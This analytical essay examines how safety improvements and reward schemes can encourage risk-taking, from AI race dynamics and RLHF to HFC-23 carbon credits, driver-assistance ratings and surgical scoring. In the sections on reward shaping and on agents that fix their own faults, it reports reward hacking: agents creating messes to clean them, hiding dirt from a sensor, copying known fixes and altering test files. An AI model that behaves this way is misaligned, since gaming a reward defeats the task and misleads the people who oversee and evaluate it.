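All these models assume that developers pay attention to the level of risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this with people playing a two-player race, and found that unsafe choices depended on the state of the race instead. If real developers behave the same way, they may become reckless when they fall behind, but not because of a safety discovery. A simple game is weak evidence about companies with legal departments and billions of dollars at stake, but it's a reason not to assume that riskier development will cancel out every safety improvement.

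Cheaper computing power raises a similar question, because companies can use it to improve either safety or performance. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the effect on safety depends on which of the two improves faster with more computing power.

### The dispute over training from human feedback

The best-known real case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI as a first step toward controlling much more powerful systems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. Critics say RLHF made chatbots marketable and so sped up the race to build the systems Christiano was worried about.

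In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) argues that RLHF research was worth doing. He says that researchers can't easily study the harder problems of control until they have solved the basic ones, and that several more ambitious methods build on RLHF. He also argues that other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway, and that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI, making progress faster and more abrupt once they noticed what it could do.

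A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, with an effect comparable to $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could use it easily and few people had realized how good language models already were. He thought training it on examples of good conversations instead would have worked about as well.

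Christiano and the critic disagreed less than they first seemed to. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most mental work, by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to 16 weeks, partly because the extra money would go more directly toward such a system. If reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was responsible for at least half of that, it accounted for at least four to eight weeks.

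The critic then had new evidence from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft seemed to have trained it without RLHF, and the critic called the result "economically unviable". If that is right, companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell. But the argument depends on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

Christiano conceded that he had expected the more ambitious methods to start working on much smaller models than they did, and that he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. In a footnote he added long after the post, he still called RLHF "great" but said people overestimate its practical effect. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

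RLHF may have added to the danger in several ways. The critic's main concern is that it brings in money, which would speed up AI even if no company felt any safer. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* also notes that reinforcement learning makes models more capable. Risk compensation is a separate possibility. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF makes models more reliable, which may make labs comfortable releasing more capable ones.

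I think it's fair to say that

RLHF helped companies sell chatbots, but its net effect on risk is unknown. The estimates in weeks cover only how much it sped up AI development. Nobody in the exchange estimated how much RLHF, or the research that built on it, reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

### How a marginal-risk baseline drifts

Companies' own release rules can also allow them to take more risk when safety improves. Several companies' safety frameworks refer to the risk a new model adds relative to competitors' models, so each release can change the baseline for the next.

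Suppose every company may release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, and the first model has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last, the 26th has about a 1.1% chance. Every company has followed the rule, but the chance that at least one of the 26 models causes a disaster is about 10%, if their risks are independent. If the rule had compared every model with the first, the second 10% increase would have broken it.

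Better safeguards don't stop the drift toward riskier AI development. If safeguards halve the risk of a company's next model, the company can build one that would be twice as dangerous without them and still be no riskier than its competitors' models.

Competition can also raise the baseline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company might cut safety testing to release sooner, which pressures the others to do the same. They all end up with less safety than they wanted and roughly the same positions in the race. Under a marginal-risk rule, the first company's cut also gives the others an official justification for following. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials might reason the same way and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

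### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits for all the leading labs. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

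A shared limit has an advantage over a marginal-risk rule, because a rival's reckless release would not by itself entitle anyone to match it. It also deals with the competitive pressure in Trager's models. As long as the limit holds, companies can't use better safeguards to justify more capability, so the safeguards reduce risk.

The effect is less clear when the limit loosens. In the model from *Notes on risk compensation*, suppose safety work doubles from 2 to 4. If the limit on capability also doubles, from 1 to 2, the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 61%. If the limit rises only to 1.5, the chance improves to 69%. Safety research therefore reduces the risk only if the limit loosens more slowly than safety improves.

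The proposal doesn't specify how fast the limit should loosen, where it should start, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. It suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but this measures capability rather than danger. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is more relevant to danger.

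Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, goes too far in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. If the rule were enforced, a lab that couldn't demonstrate adequate safeguards would have to stop. But the proposal sets no numerical threshold and names no enforcer, so it is hard to tell which labs, if any, would have to stop.

The meaning of "adequate" also matters, because risk adds up as successive thresholds are crossed. If crossing each threshold carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, crossing ten carries almost a 10% chance. To keep the total below 2% for any number of thresholds, the permitted risk would have to shrink each time, for example by half.

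## Rewards for creating a danger and removing it

Paying people for each harm they prevent gives them a reason to create dangers they can then remove. In the best-documented case, chemical factories earned money through carbon markets by destroying a greenhouse gas they had produced themselves.

### The refrigerant factories

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, limited developed countries' emissions. Its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let them meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that a project had kept out of the atmosphere.

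Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and an ingredient of Teflon, also produce a waste gas called HFC-23. The Clean Development Mechanism treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equivalent to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits. Wara (2008), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, calculated the revenue for a factory that produced 3% as much HFC-23 as HCFC-22. At €10 a credit, the factory earned €3.51 in credits for every kilogram of refrigerant it made, while destroying the waste cost about €0.09. The refrigerant itself sold for about €1.60 a kilogram.

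Before the scheme, factories in developing countries released all their HFC-23, so the baseline was that a factory would have released whatever it now destroyed. But the factory had some control over how much of this waste gas it made, and could therefore raise its own baseline.

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and 200 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste. Destroying the HFC-23 earns 2.34 million credits. If the factory lets its waste rise to 300 tonnes, it earns 3.51 million. The extra credits bring in €11.7 million, and destroying the extra gas costs about €300,000. No HFC-23 escapes in either case, but each credit lets its buyer emit another tonne of carbon dioxide, and no real reduction offsets 1.17 million of those tonnes.

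The CDM's board had foreseen the problem and admitted only existing factories. It also set two caps, according to a note by the UNFCCC, the UN climate body. A factory could not earn credits on more refrigerant than it had made in its best year from 2000 to 2004, or on a waste rate above 3%. If the factory's past waste rate was lower, that rate became the cap.

These rules rewarded factories for making a lot of refrigerant and waste in the years that set the caps. Wara found that refrigerant output at participating factories grew by 50% in that period, when analysts had predicted 33%, though he couldn't tell whether credits or ordinary demand explained the difference. The factories also reported an average waste rate of 2.99%, while the chemical company DuPont had got its rate as low as 1.3% at its American plant. The board had chosen its 3% limit because that was roughly the average that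 factories in developing countries reported, so the 2.99% is less suspicious than it looks.

Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, had better evidence. He compared periods when factories could claim credits with periods when they couldn't, and found that the factories made significantly less HFC-23 when it earned them nothing. The amount of refrigerant they made also seemed to depend mainly on the scheme's rules.

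Even without any cheating, the payments were far larger than they needed to be. The 19 participating factories expected to earn about 82 million credits a year, worth €820 million at €10 each. Wara estimated that destroying all the HFC-23 in the developing world would cost about $31 million a year. He had already complained in Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007) that the scheme was "funneling all of the money" for cutting emissions in developing countries into this one industry. Among other reforms, he proposed replacing the market with a fund that pays for reductions directly. If the fund only reimburses the cost of destroying the gas, a factory gains nothing by making more of it.

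### What happened when Russia dropped the safeguards

Russian plants earned credits under Joint Implementation, a related Kyoto scheme. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) report in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* that two projects at first followed the CDM's rules, including its safeguards against making extra waste. In June 2011 the projects switched to a method without the safeguards and applied it retroactively from January 2010. This account draws on an analysis that Schneider and Kollmuss published the same year.

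In the second quarter of 2011, the plants began generating more waste HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, both powerful greenhouse gases, than they ever had. A third project, which never had safeguards, also produced far more waste once it could earn credits. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, which higher demand for the product wouldn't explain. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66% to 79% of those issued for the periods without safeguards.

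Kollmuss acknowledged in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* that the researchers could not prove fraud, and a Russian carbon-market expert disputed their findings. But the timing is hard to explain as coincidence. The checks were also poor. In some periods, the projects reported destroying more HFC-23 than they had generated, and the auditor did not object.

### New rules, and a defense of the old ones

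The CDM's board had suspended its HFC-23 method in 2010, after a campaign group asked for a revision and a UN panel found major loopholes, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011). *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) then banned HFC-23 credits from the EU's emissions trading system from January 2013. The European Commission adopted the ban in the same month that the Russian projects dropped their safeguards.

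UNFCCC's *Approaches for AM0001* discusses lowering the waste rate that could earn credits to 1%, or to a figure such as 1.2% for factories that also destroyed gas from production lines outside the scheme. Both rates are below DuPont's 1.3%, so nearly every factory would already exceed them and would earn nothing extra by raising its waste rate. It could still profit from making more refrigerant, up to the cap. The board adopted a stricter method, but campaigners complained in PR Newswire's *Massive climate subsidies to super greenhouse gas industry to continue* that it didn't apply to crediting periods already under way.

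The scheme may have done less damage overall than these cases suggest. Munnings and Bento, in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, conclude that the CDM credited some factories for reductions that weren't real and failed to credit real reductions at others, and that the two errors probably almost cancel out. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016) reports that the study covered 12 projects in China and Mexico. Some had increased production while the baselines were being set. Production later grew well beyond the caps, and factories destroyed gas without getting credit for it.

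This is a fair defense of the total, and it shows how much the caps mattered. It doesn't show that paying for each tonne destroyed was harmless, because the Russian plants responded to that incentive within months of losing their safeguards. The result also depends on HFC-23 being very cheap to destroy. If destruction had cost nearly as much as a credit was worth, factories would have had little reason to join a scheme that paid for only part of what they destroyed.

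Since 2020, an international agreement has required countries to capture and destroy HFC-23 whether or not anyone pays them. EIA, an environmental campaign group, reports that emissions reached a record 17,300 tonnes in 2019. The credits never covered new factories, which could keep releasing the gas.

### The robot that spills and the bicycle that circles

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the same problem in machine learning. A cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it cleans up may make messes so that it can clean them. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and comes to repeat those that earn the most reward, so a robot that happens to knock over a bucket and mop up the water may learn to do it again without any plan to cheat.

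The robot is hypothetical, but an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle behaved similarly. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded the agent for riding toward a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. On each circle, it earned a reward while riding toward the goal and received no penalty while riding back.

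### Making the loop worth nothing

Klassen's slides explain a solution that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, gives every state of the world a number, called its potential and written Φ. Whenever the agent moves from one state to the next, it gets an extra reward:

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of a reward's value that remains if it comes one step later. Suppose γ is 0.9, a safe state has a potential of 0, and a dangerous state has a potential of −1.

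| What happens | Calculation | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent creates a danger | 0.9 × (−1) − 0 | −0.9 |
| The danger continues for a step | 0.9 × (−1) − (−1) | +0.1 |
| The agent removes the danger | 0.9 × 0 − (−1) | +1 |

If the agent creates a danger and removes it one step later, the +1 for removing it is worth 0.9 at the time the danger began, which cancels the −0.9 for creating it. Waiting a step before removing it doesn't help, because −0.9 + 0.09 + 0.81 is also zero. A robot that earned 1 for each cleaning and lost nothing for spilling would gain 0.9 from the first spill and cleaning, and about 4.7 in total if it repeated them forever.

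The loop is worthless because the formula subtracts at each step the potential it added at the step before. Shaping never changes the best behavior because, in any given state, it lowers the long-run value of every available action by the same amount, Φ(state). According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other kind of extra reward can make an agent behave worse, unless the designer knows more about the task.

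But the same proof shows that shaping gives an agent no lasting reason to remove a danger. An agent that starts in a dangerous state and removes the danger at once gets a shaping reward of 1. An agent that leaves the danger alone forever gets 0.1 at every step, which also adds up to 1 after discounting. The reason to remove the danger has to come from the main reward, for example a large loss if a crash occurs. Shaping only gives the agent earlier feedback about which actions will increase that reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the usefulness of this feedback depends on the task's own rewards and the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is.

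Evaluations of real systems usually lack what the method needs. A car's log may begin when an exhausted driver is already on the road. The evaluator then sees the +1 for getting the driver home but not the −0.9 for the decision to set out, and records a save. Including that decision isn't enough to make the score fair, because a car that protects someone who would have driven anyway would then also get zero. If the main reward is a count of saves, shaping will preserve the incentive to create dangers.

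The evaluator must also distinguish a safe state from one that only looks safe. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a small simulated room in which an agent can carry dirt to a bin or put a rug over it. The sensor registers covered dirt as clean, so hiding the dirt earns as much as picking it up and takes less work. A potential based on that sensor would also treat covered dirt as clean.

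### The vase on the conveyor belt

Another way to discourage an agent from doing damage is to penalize its side effects. At each step, the agent gets its usual reward minus a penalty for how far the world has moved from a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) show in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that a badly chosen baseline can make an agent rescue something and then undo the rescue.

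In one of their simulations, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and the agent loses 1 point for each step in which the world differs from that baseline. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an agent that saves it and leaves it alone loses a point at every step and ends up with about 30. If the agent collects the reward and soon puts the vase back on the belt to break, it ends up with about 48.

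Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. They compared three baselines.

| Baseline | What the agent does with the vase | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state: the world as it was at the start | Saves it and leaves it alone | Discourages changes that should happen |
| Inaction: the world if the agent had never acted | Often saves it, then puts it back to break | Penalizes the agent for as long as a rescue lasts |
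| Stepwise inaction: the world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Saves it and leaves it alone | Excuses harm that would also follow from doing nothing |

The starting-state baseline works for the vase because the vase was intact at the start. It fails in another simulation, where a plate of sushi travels along a belt toward a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change, so under two of the three measures of change that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent takes the plate off the belt to stop the customer from eating.

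The inaction baseline handles the sushi correctly, since the customer would have eaten it anyway. The same baseline led to offsetting with the vase under most versions of the penalty. The clear exceptions were versions that ignored reversible changes. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so those versions never penalized the rescue and the agent had nothing to offset.

Stepwise inaction passed both tests. It penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent can't reduce an earlier penalty by breaking the vase. But the penalty has to include the action's later effects. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the new baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare how the world would develop after each action with how it would have developed without it, assuming in both cases that the agent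 does nothing more.

This method gives the right answer for the 1,000 tired workers if an evaluator knows how many drives the system enabled and also gives credit for harm prevented. Drawing 500 more people onto the road counts as adding 5.0 crashes, because the comparison assumes that the system won't help them afterwards. The assistance is then credited with preventing 4.2 crashes, so the net benefit is −0.8.

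But "doing nothing" can be a poor standard when an agent is driving a car. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash. The penalty would not count coffee the agent spills in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Continuing to follow the road might be a better default, but they say it is hard to define such a default in a way that works for every task.

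### Agents that fix their own faults

It is hard to find a clear report from 2025 or 2026 of a language-model agent that earned credit for fixing a fault it had introduced, but easy to find related behavior. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their rewards, describes agents that call a search tool but then guess the answer, and agents that learn to satisfy an automatic checker instead of doing the task.

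*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that coding agents earned credit for repairs they had copied. On one task, fixing a well-known web framework, the model found the real fix in the project's history and applied it. Other agents recovered missing code from leftover copies elsewhere in the system. The developers removed the copies and the history that revealed the fixes, and prevented agents from altering the test files. Copying made the agents look more skilled than they were, but they did not create the danger, because the faults were already there.

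The scoring of these tasks may explain why agents don't plant faults. A typical coding test starts with a fault that somebody else made and checks whether the program works at the end, so adding another fault and removing it earns nothing extra. If an evaluation rewarded each repair, or a company counted the flaws its AI found in code the AI had written, an agent could score higher by writing careless first drafts, even if it never set out to plant a fault.

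*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It tested language-model agents in simple simulated environments and concluded that reward hacking follows from training capable models on imperfect measures of what people want. If so, better training methods alone may not prevent it, and designers who reward an AI for repairing faults will also have to penalize it for causing them.

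## Ways to score a system that both enables and rescues

A published safety score is a kind of reward, because AI makers will try to raise it. Ideally, they could raise it only by making people safer. A count of prevented harms fails this test badly, but the alternatives also have weaknesses.

### Five scores for the tired workers

Without assistance, 200 of the 1,000 exhausted workers drive home. With the unmonitored system, 700 do. With the version that refuses to assist sleepy drivers for long, 250 do. Both versions cut the risk per drive from 1% to 0.4%.

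| Score | Unmonitored version | Monitored version |
|---|---|---|
| Counted saves | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Net effect on crashes | 0.8 more | 1.0 fewer |
| Danger enabled, danger averted | 5.0, 4.2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Capped score (out of 100) | 37.5 | 60 |
| Crashes compared with the monitored version | 1.8 more | none |

Danger enabled is the number of crashes the enabled trips would produce without assistance, and danger averted equals the counted saves. The capped score is the lower of two marks, protection and restraint. Protection is the percentage cut in risk per drive, which is 60 for both versions. Restraint is the percentage of people who still stay off the road, out of the 800 who would have done so without the system. It is 37.5 for the unmonitored version and about 94 for the monitored one.

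Only the count of saves favors the unmonitored version. That count also undervalues a system that avoids danger early. In its European file, Tesla reports that emergency braking activated 74% to 84% less often per mile on FSD than when people drove Teslas by hand. If each activation counted as a save, FSD would score worse for having fewer close calls. A maker could raise the count by letting the car follow others closely and brake late.

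The net effect shows whether more or fewer people crash, but not who crashes. Suppose another system cuts the risk per drive to 0.1% and all 1,000 workers use it. They would have 1.0 crash on average, the same as with the monitored version. But four-fifths of those crashes would happen to people who would not otherwise have driven, compared with one-fifth for the monitored version. The net effect also depends heavily on the estimate of how many people would have driven anyway. If a maker could persuade an evaluator that the number was 280 instead of 200, the unmonitored system's net effect would fall from 0.8 extra crashes to zero.

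Reporting danger enabled and danger averted separately shows whether the maker should work on better braking or on keeping sleepy people off the road. But both figures depend on how risky the enabled trips would have been without assistance, which nobody observes. A maker could also advertise the 4.2 and leave the 5.0 in an appendix.

A cap stops a maker from offsetting poor restraint with better braking. But it is unfair to a system that hardly needs restraint. The system that cuts the risk to 0.1% would score zero because everybody drives, even though it halves the number of crashes. A cap therefore suits partial automation, which depends on an alert driver, much better than it suits a driverless taxi.

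Comparing the system with a safer version is the best way to find a fault the maker could fix. But the result depends on which safer version the evaluator picks, and the maker has an incentive to propose one that is only slightly safer or to claim that a much safer one is impossible to build. If the monitored version had drawn 600 drivers, it would have had 2.4 crashes, and the unmonitored version would have looked only slightly worse. The comparison would not have shown that both were worse than no system.

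### Complications and rescues in surgery

Hospitals have a similar problem, since surgeons cause some of the complications they treat. Silber and colleagues introduced the term "failure to rescue" in *Hospital and patient characteristics associated with death after surgery* (1992), a study of 5,972 Medicare patients who had gallbladder or prostate operations. It means death after a complication. If only patients with complications die, then

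Death rate = complication rate × death rate among patients with complications

Suppose 30% of surgical patients at one hospital have complications and 10% of those die, while at another hospital 10% have complications and 20% of those die. The first hospital rescues a larger share of its patients with complications (90% versus 80%) and more patients per 100 operations (27 versus 8). But 3 of every 100 patients die at the first hospital and 2 of every 100 at the second, so if the two treat similar patients, the second is the safer place to have surgery.

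Ignoring rescue would be a mistake, however. Among 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery from 2005 to 2007, the death rate was 6.9% at the fifth of hospitals where it was highest and 3.5% at the fifth where it was lowest. Major complications were only slightly more common at the hospitals with the highest death rates, at 18.2% compared with 16.2%. But 21.4% of patients with major complications died at those hospitals, compared with 12.5% at the hospitals with the lowest death rates. Comparing only complication rates would have missed most of the difference in death rates.

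*Failure to rescue following anatomical lung resection* summarizes Silber as concluding that complications depend on the patient's characteristics, while failure to rescue is associated with the hospital's. This is a good reason to judge hospitals partly by their rescues, but a weaker reason to judge driver assistance that way, because the maker influences how many tired people set out. A comparable hospital would talk healthy people into operations they didn't need and then treat the complications very well.

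A hospital can also lower its failure-to-rescue rate without improving care by counting more minor complications. If 20 of 100 patients with severe complications die, the rate is 20%. If the hospital starts including 100 patients with minor complications, none of whom die, the rate falls to 10%. *Failure to Rescue After Surgery for Pancreatic Cancer* (Uramatsu, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 studies and found a pooled rate of 13.2% for deaths within 90 days of surgery among patients with severe complications. The pooled rate was 7.4% for a group of studies that mostly counted 30-day deaths after "serious/major" complications. The studies covered different patients, so definitions may not explain the whole gap. The reviewers couldn't determine a rate for 15 of the 52 studies. They recommend that researchers state exactly which deaths and complications they count.

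### The same scores for a chatbot

Suppose 10,000 people with depression get access to a chatbot (all numbers here are invented). Without it, 300 of them would reach a crisis within a year, and 20% of those, or 60 people, would get no help in time. With it, some users drift away from their friends and 500 reach a crisis. But the chatbot refers people to crisis lines, so only 15% of the 500, or 75 people, get no help in time.

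Of the 500 chatbot users who reach a crisis, 75 (15%) get no help. At the 20% rate expected without the chatbot's intervention, 100 would have got none, so the chatbot is credited with 25 saves. But 200 of those crises would not have happened without the chatbot. Danger enabled is therefore 40 people (20% of 200) and danger averted is 25, for a net effect of 15 more people without help. Suppose a safer version discourages very long sessions and urges users to contact someone they know, so that only 320 people reach a crisis. At the same 15% rate, 48 would get no help, which is 27 fewer than with the original chatbot.

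A capped score is harder to construct for the chatbot. An evaluator might give it 90 out of 100 for its replies in a crisis and 40 for keeping users in touch with other people, and the lower mark would cap its overall score at 40. But both marks would be judgments, unsupported by any measurement comparable to a percentage cut in crash risk.

Timing also makes chatbots harder to score. Isolation can develop over months, while a referral takes one message, so an evaluator who tests short conversations will see the referral and miss the isolation. Companies could also game the score by adding a hotline number to every reply, which would multiply the referrals without giving anyone more help. If a company also counted 500 people who were just having a bad day as crises, the share of crises without help would fall from 15% to 7.5%, the same dilution as in surgery.

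### How Euro NCAP grades assisted driving

Euro NCAP, a European organization that tests cars and publishes star ratings, already uses a partly capped score for partial automation in its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026). Testers give a car up to 100 points for how well it controls speed and steering (Vehicle Assistance) and up to 100 for how well it keeps the driver involved (Driver Engagement). The lower of the two becomes the car's Assistance Competence score. Testers then add up to 100 points for Safety Backup, which covers collision avoidance, blocked sensors and drivers who fall asleep or stop responding.

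| Grade | Points needed, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Very Good | 160 |
| Good | 140 |
| Moderate | 120 |
| Entry | 100 |

Under the cap, a maker whose car steers well but lets the driver's attention wander gains nothing from better steering. Safety Backup points aren't capped, so good rescues can still make up for poor engagement. In Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025), a Tesla Model S with Autopilot scored 30% for Assistance Competence and 94% for Safety Backup, and was graded Moderate. The MG ZS got the same grade with 65% and 62%, according to Carscoops. Euro NCAP criticized the Tesla for "possible overreliance" and noted that Autopilot didn't use the cabin camera to monitor the driver. If the cap had applied to the whole score, the Tesla would have scored 30 out of 100 and the MG 62.

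Under the current thresholds, a car with no points for engagement could still earn an Entry grade if its Safety Backup score were perfect. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving gradings* acknowledges that unbalanced cars with a good backup end up in the Moderate category. That may be reasonable for a grade meant to help people choose a car, since a good backup protects them. But the Moderate grade doesn't distinguish a balanced, mediocre system from one that combines excellent rescues with weak engagement.

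The 2026 protocol partly closes this gap. A car with assisted driving must now score at least half the points for driver monitoring and at least half for letting the driver steer along with the system before it can earn any driver-monitoring points in the main star rating. Better emergency braking can't make up for failing either requirement.

Carmakers can easily earn some of the points without changing how the car behaves. A system name that includes "assist" earns 10 points, and one that includes "auto" or "pilot" earns none. Scoring the name is reasonable because it could affect what drivers expect, but renaming a product is much cheaper than redesigning it. Carmakers also submit their own descriptions of how the driver monitoring performs, which the laboratory spot-checks.

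The protocol lets carmakers relax driver monitoring somewhat when assistance is on. A car that warns a distracted driver after 3 seconds in manual driving may wait up to 4.5 seconds with assistance on, provided that it keeps the normal timing in at least some demanding situations. A car can also earn 5 points for detecting a sleeping driver, warning them and increasing the distance to the car ahead. It can earn up to 15 more for stopping safely when the driver is unresponsive, with the most for moving into an emergency lane. These features are sensible, but they may also reassure tired people before they set out, and Euro NCAP doesn't measure that effect.

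### The IIHS safeguard ratings

IIHS rates only the safeguards, so good steering can't improve a system's rating. To earn a good rating, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, give visual and audible warnings, and slow the car to a stop if the driver ignores them. It must also prevent drivers from using the automation above 80 mph or with emergency braking turned off.

The latest results are from March 2024. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* lists 14 systems and rates none of them good. It rates Lexus Teammate acceptable, GM's Super Cruise and one of Nissan's systems marginal, and the other 11, including Tesla's Autopilot and FSD, poor. The Tesla ratings are for 2023 software, so they are weak evidence about current versions.

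The overall rating doesn't show how widely a system's individual marks can differ. Ford's BlueCruise was rated acceptable for driver monitoring, the best mark any system received in that category, but poor overall. Super Cruise was rated poor for monitoring but did better overall. The individual marks are more useful to a buyer worried about drowsiness.

IIHS introduced the ratings to encourage carmakers to add safeguards (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). The ratings do this without estimating crashes. But a safeguard that works well in a test could still fail to deter tired people who don't know about it or have learned to defeat it. Neither IIHS nor Euro NCAP counts how many people decide to drive because of the system.

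### How to measure the missing behavior

The best way to count those people is a randomized trial that begins before anyone decides to drive. Makers may not want to withhold a product from some customers for good. A stepped-wedge trial avoids this because every group eventually gets the intervention, in random order. Groups still waiting serve as the comparison, which helps separate the effect of the intervention from changes that affect every group, such as bad weather. *TRACE (Routine posTsuRgical Anesthesia visit to improve patient outComE)* used this design to test routine anesthesia visits after surgery.

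A carmaker could do the same with a software update. Researchers would count trips and every crash in each town, including crashes with the system off and crashes that injured pedestrians. Randomizing towns is better than randomizing owners if one person's car affects other people, for instance when a tired worker gives three colleagues a lift.

Serious crashes are rare, so the trial would have to be large. Suppose each owner drives 10,000 miles a year and manual driving produces 0.5 major collisions per million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in collisions, researchers would need about 300,000 owners in each group for a year. To detect a halving, they would need about 10,000. Randomizing towns instead of individual owners would require more owners, since people in the same town resemble each other. Late-night drives are far more common than collisions, so a much smaller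 trial could show whether people take more of them.

The analysis should compare everyone offered the system with everyone not offered it, whether or not they use it. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. People who turn the system on may differ from those who don't, but random assignment makes the two full groups alike on average. But people who never use the system dilute the effect. If 40% of the people offered the system used it, and it caused 0.8 extra crashes per 1,000 users, the trial would show 0.32 extra crashes per 1,000 people offered it. Researchers can divide 0.32 by 0.4 to recover the 0.8, as long as the offer had no effect on people who never used the system.

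When a trial isn't possible, a maker's existing records can help. Most connected cars could log how often their owners drove after midnight in the months before and after they got the system. But people may buy driver assistance because they have just taken a job with night shifts. Comparing them with owners who took similar jobs but got the system later would partly correct for this. Records are also much better for detecting extra driving than for detecting that someone stopped taking the bus.

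User studies can examine the decision to take the risk. Researchers could lend cars to night-shift workers, turn on driver assistance in a random half of them, and ask each worker at the end of a shift whether they would rather drive or take a free taxi. The taxi makes the study safer, but most workers don't normally have such a good alternative, so the study would probably underestimate how many would drive. For chatbots, a study could give half the participants access and ask all of them to keep a diary of whom they talked to when they felt low. People behave differently when they know researchers are watching, and a few weeks may be too short for habits to change. Such studies are better at showing whether people change their behavior than at estimating how much.

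### When nobody knows what people would have done

Evaluators often know the risk with and without the system but not how much people would have driven without it. They should then report the break-even ratio. For the tired workers it is 2.5, so a reader who thinks driving might triple can see that the system would then do harm.

The same calculation works for the real figures in Tesla's European file. If FSD caused the whole 45% difference in highway collisions, owners could drive about 80% more highway miles before it stopped reducing total collisions.

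That assumes the extra miles are no more dangerous than the rest. If an enabled mile with a tired driver were five times as dangerous as an ordinary mile on FSD, owners could drive only about 16% more before reaching the break-even point. An evaluator should therefore report the break-even point for several assumptions about the extra trips, including unfavorable ones. If the system still does well under all of them, the evaluator doesn't need a precise estimate of behavior.

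### A minimum report

An evaluator can report more than one score. The table gives a short report, filled in for the unmonitored system, that would let readers check most claims a maker might make. The table assumes that one crash in four injures somebody outside the car.

| Item | Result for 1,000 tired workers |
|---|---|
| Baseline | No driver assistance |
| Tired drives | 200 without the system, 700 with it |
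| Risk per drive | 1% without, 0.4% with |
| Total crashes | 2.0 without, 2.8 with |
| Net effect | 0.8 more crashes |
| Crashes injuring people outside the car | 0.5 without, 0.7 with |
| Counted saves | 4.2, of which 3.0 on enabled trips |
| Break-even ratio | 2.5 (actual increase in drives: 3.5 times) |
| Safer version | 1.0 crash with driver monitoring |
| Evidence | How researchers measured each figure, margins of error, who held the data |

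People outside the car are worse off too. They are injured in 40% more crashes and get none of the convenience. The report should also list any gains it doesn't count, such as the value of sleeping in one's own bed.

Random variation in crash counts could easily change the verdict. If one such town went without the system for 30 nights and a similar town used it, they would have about 60 and 84 crashes on average, a difference only just large enough to distinguish from chance. Ten pairs of towns would have about 600 crashes without the system and 840 with it, which would settle the question if the towns were otherwise alike.

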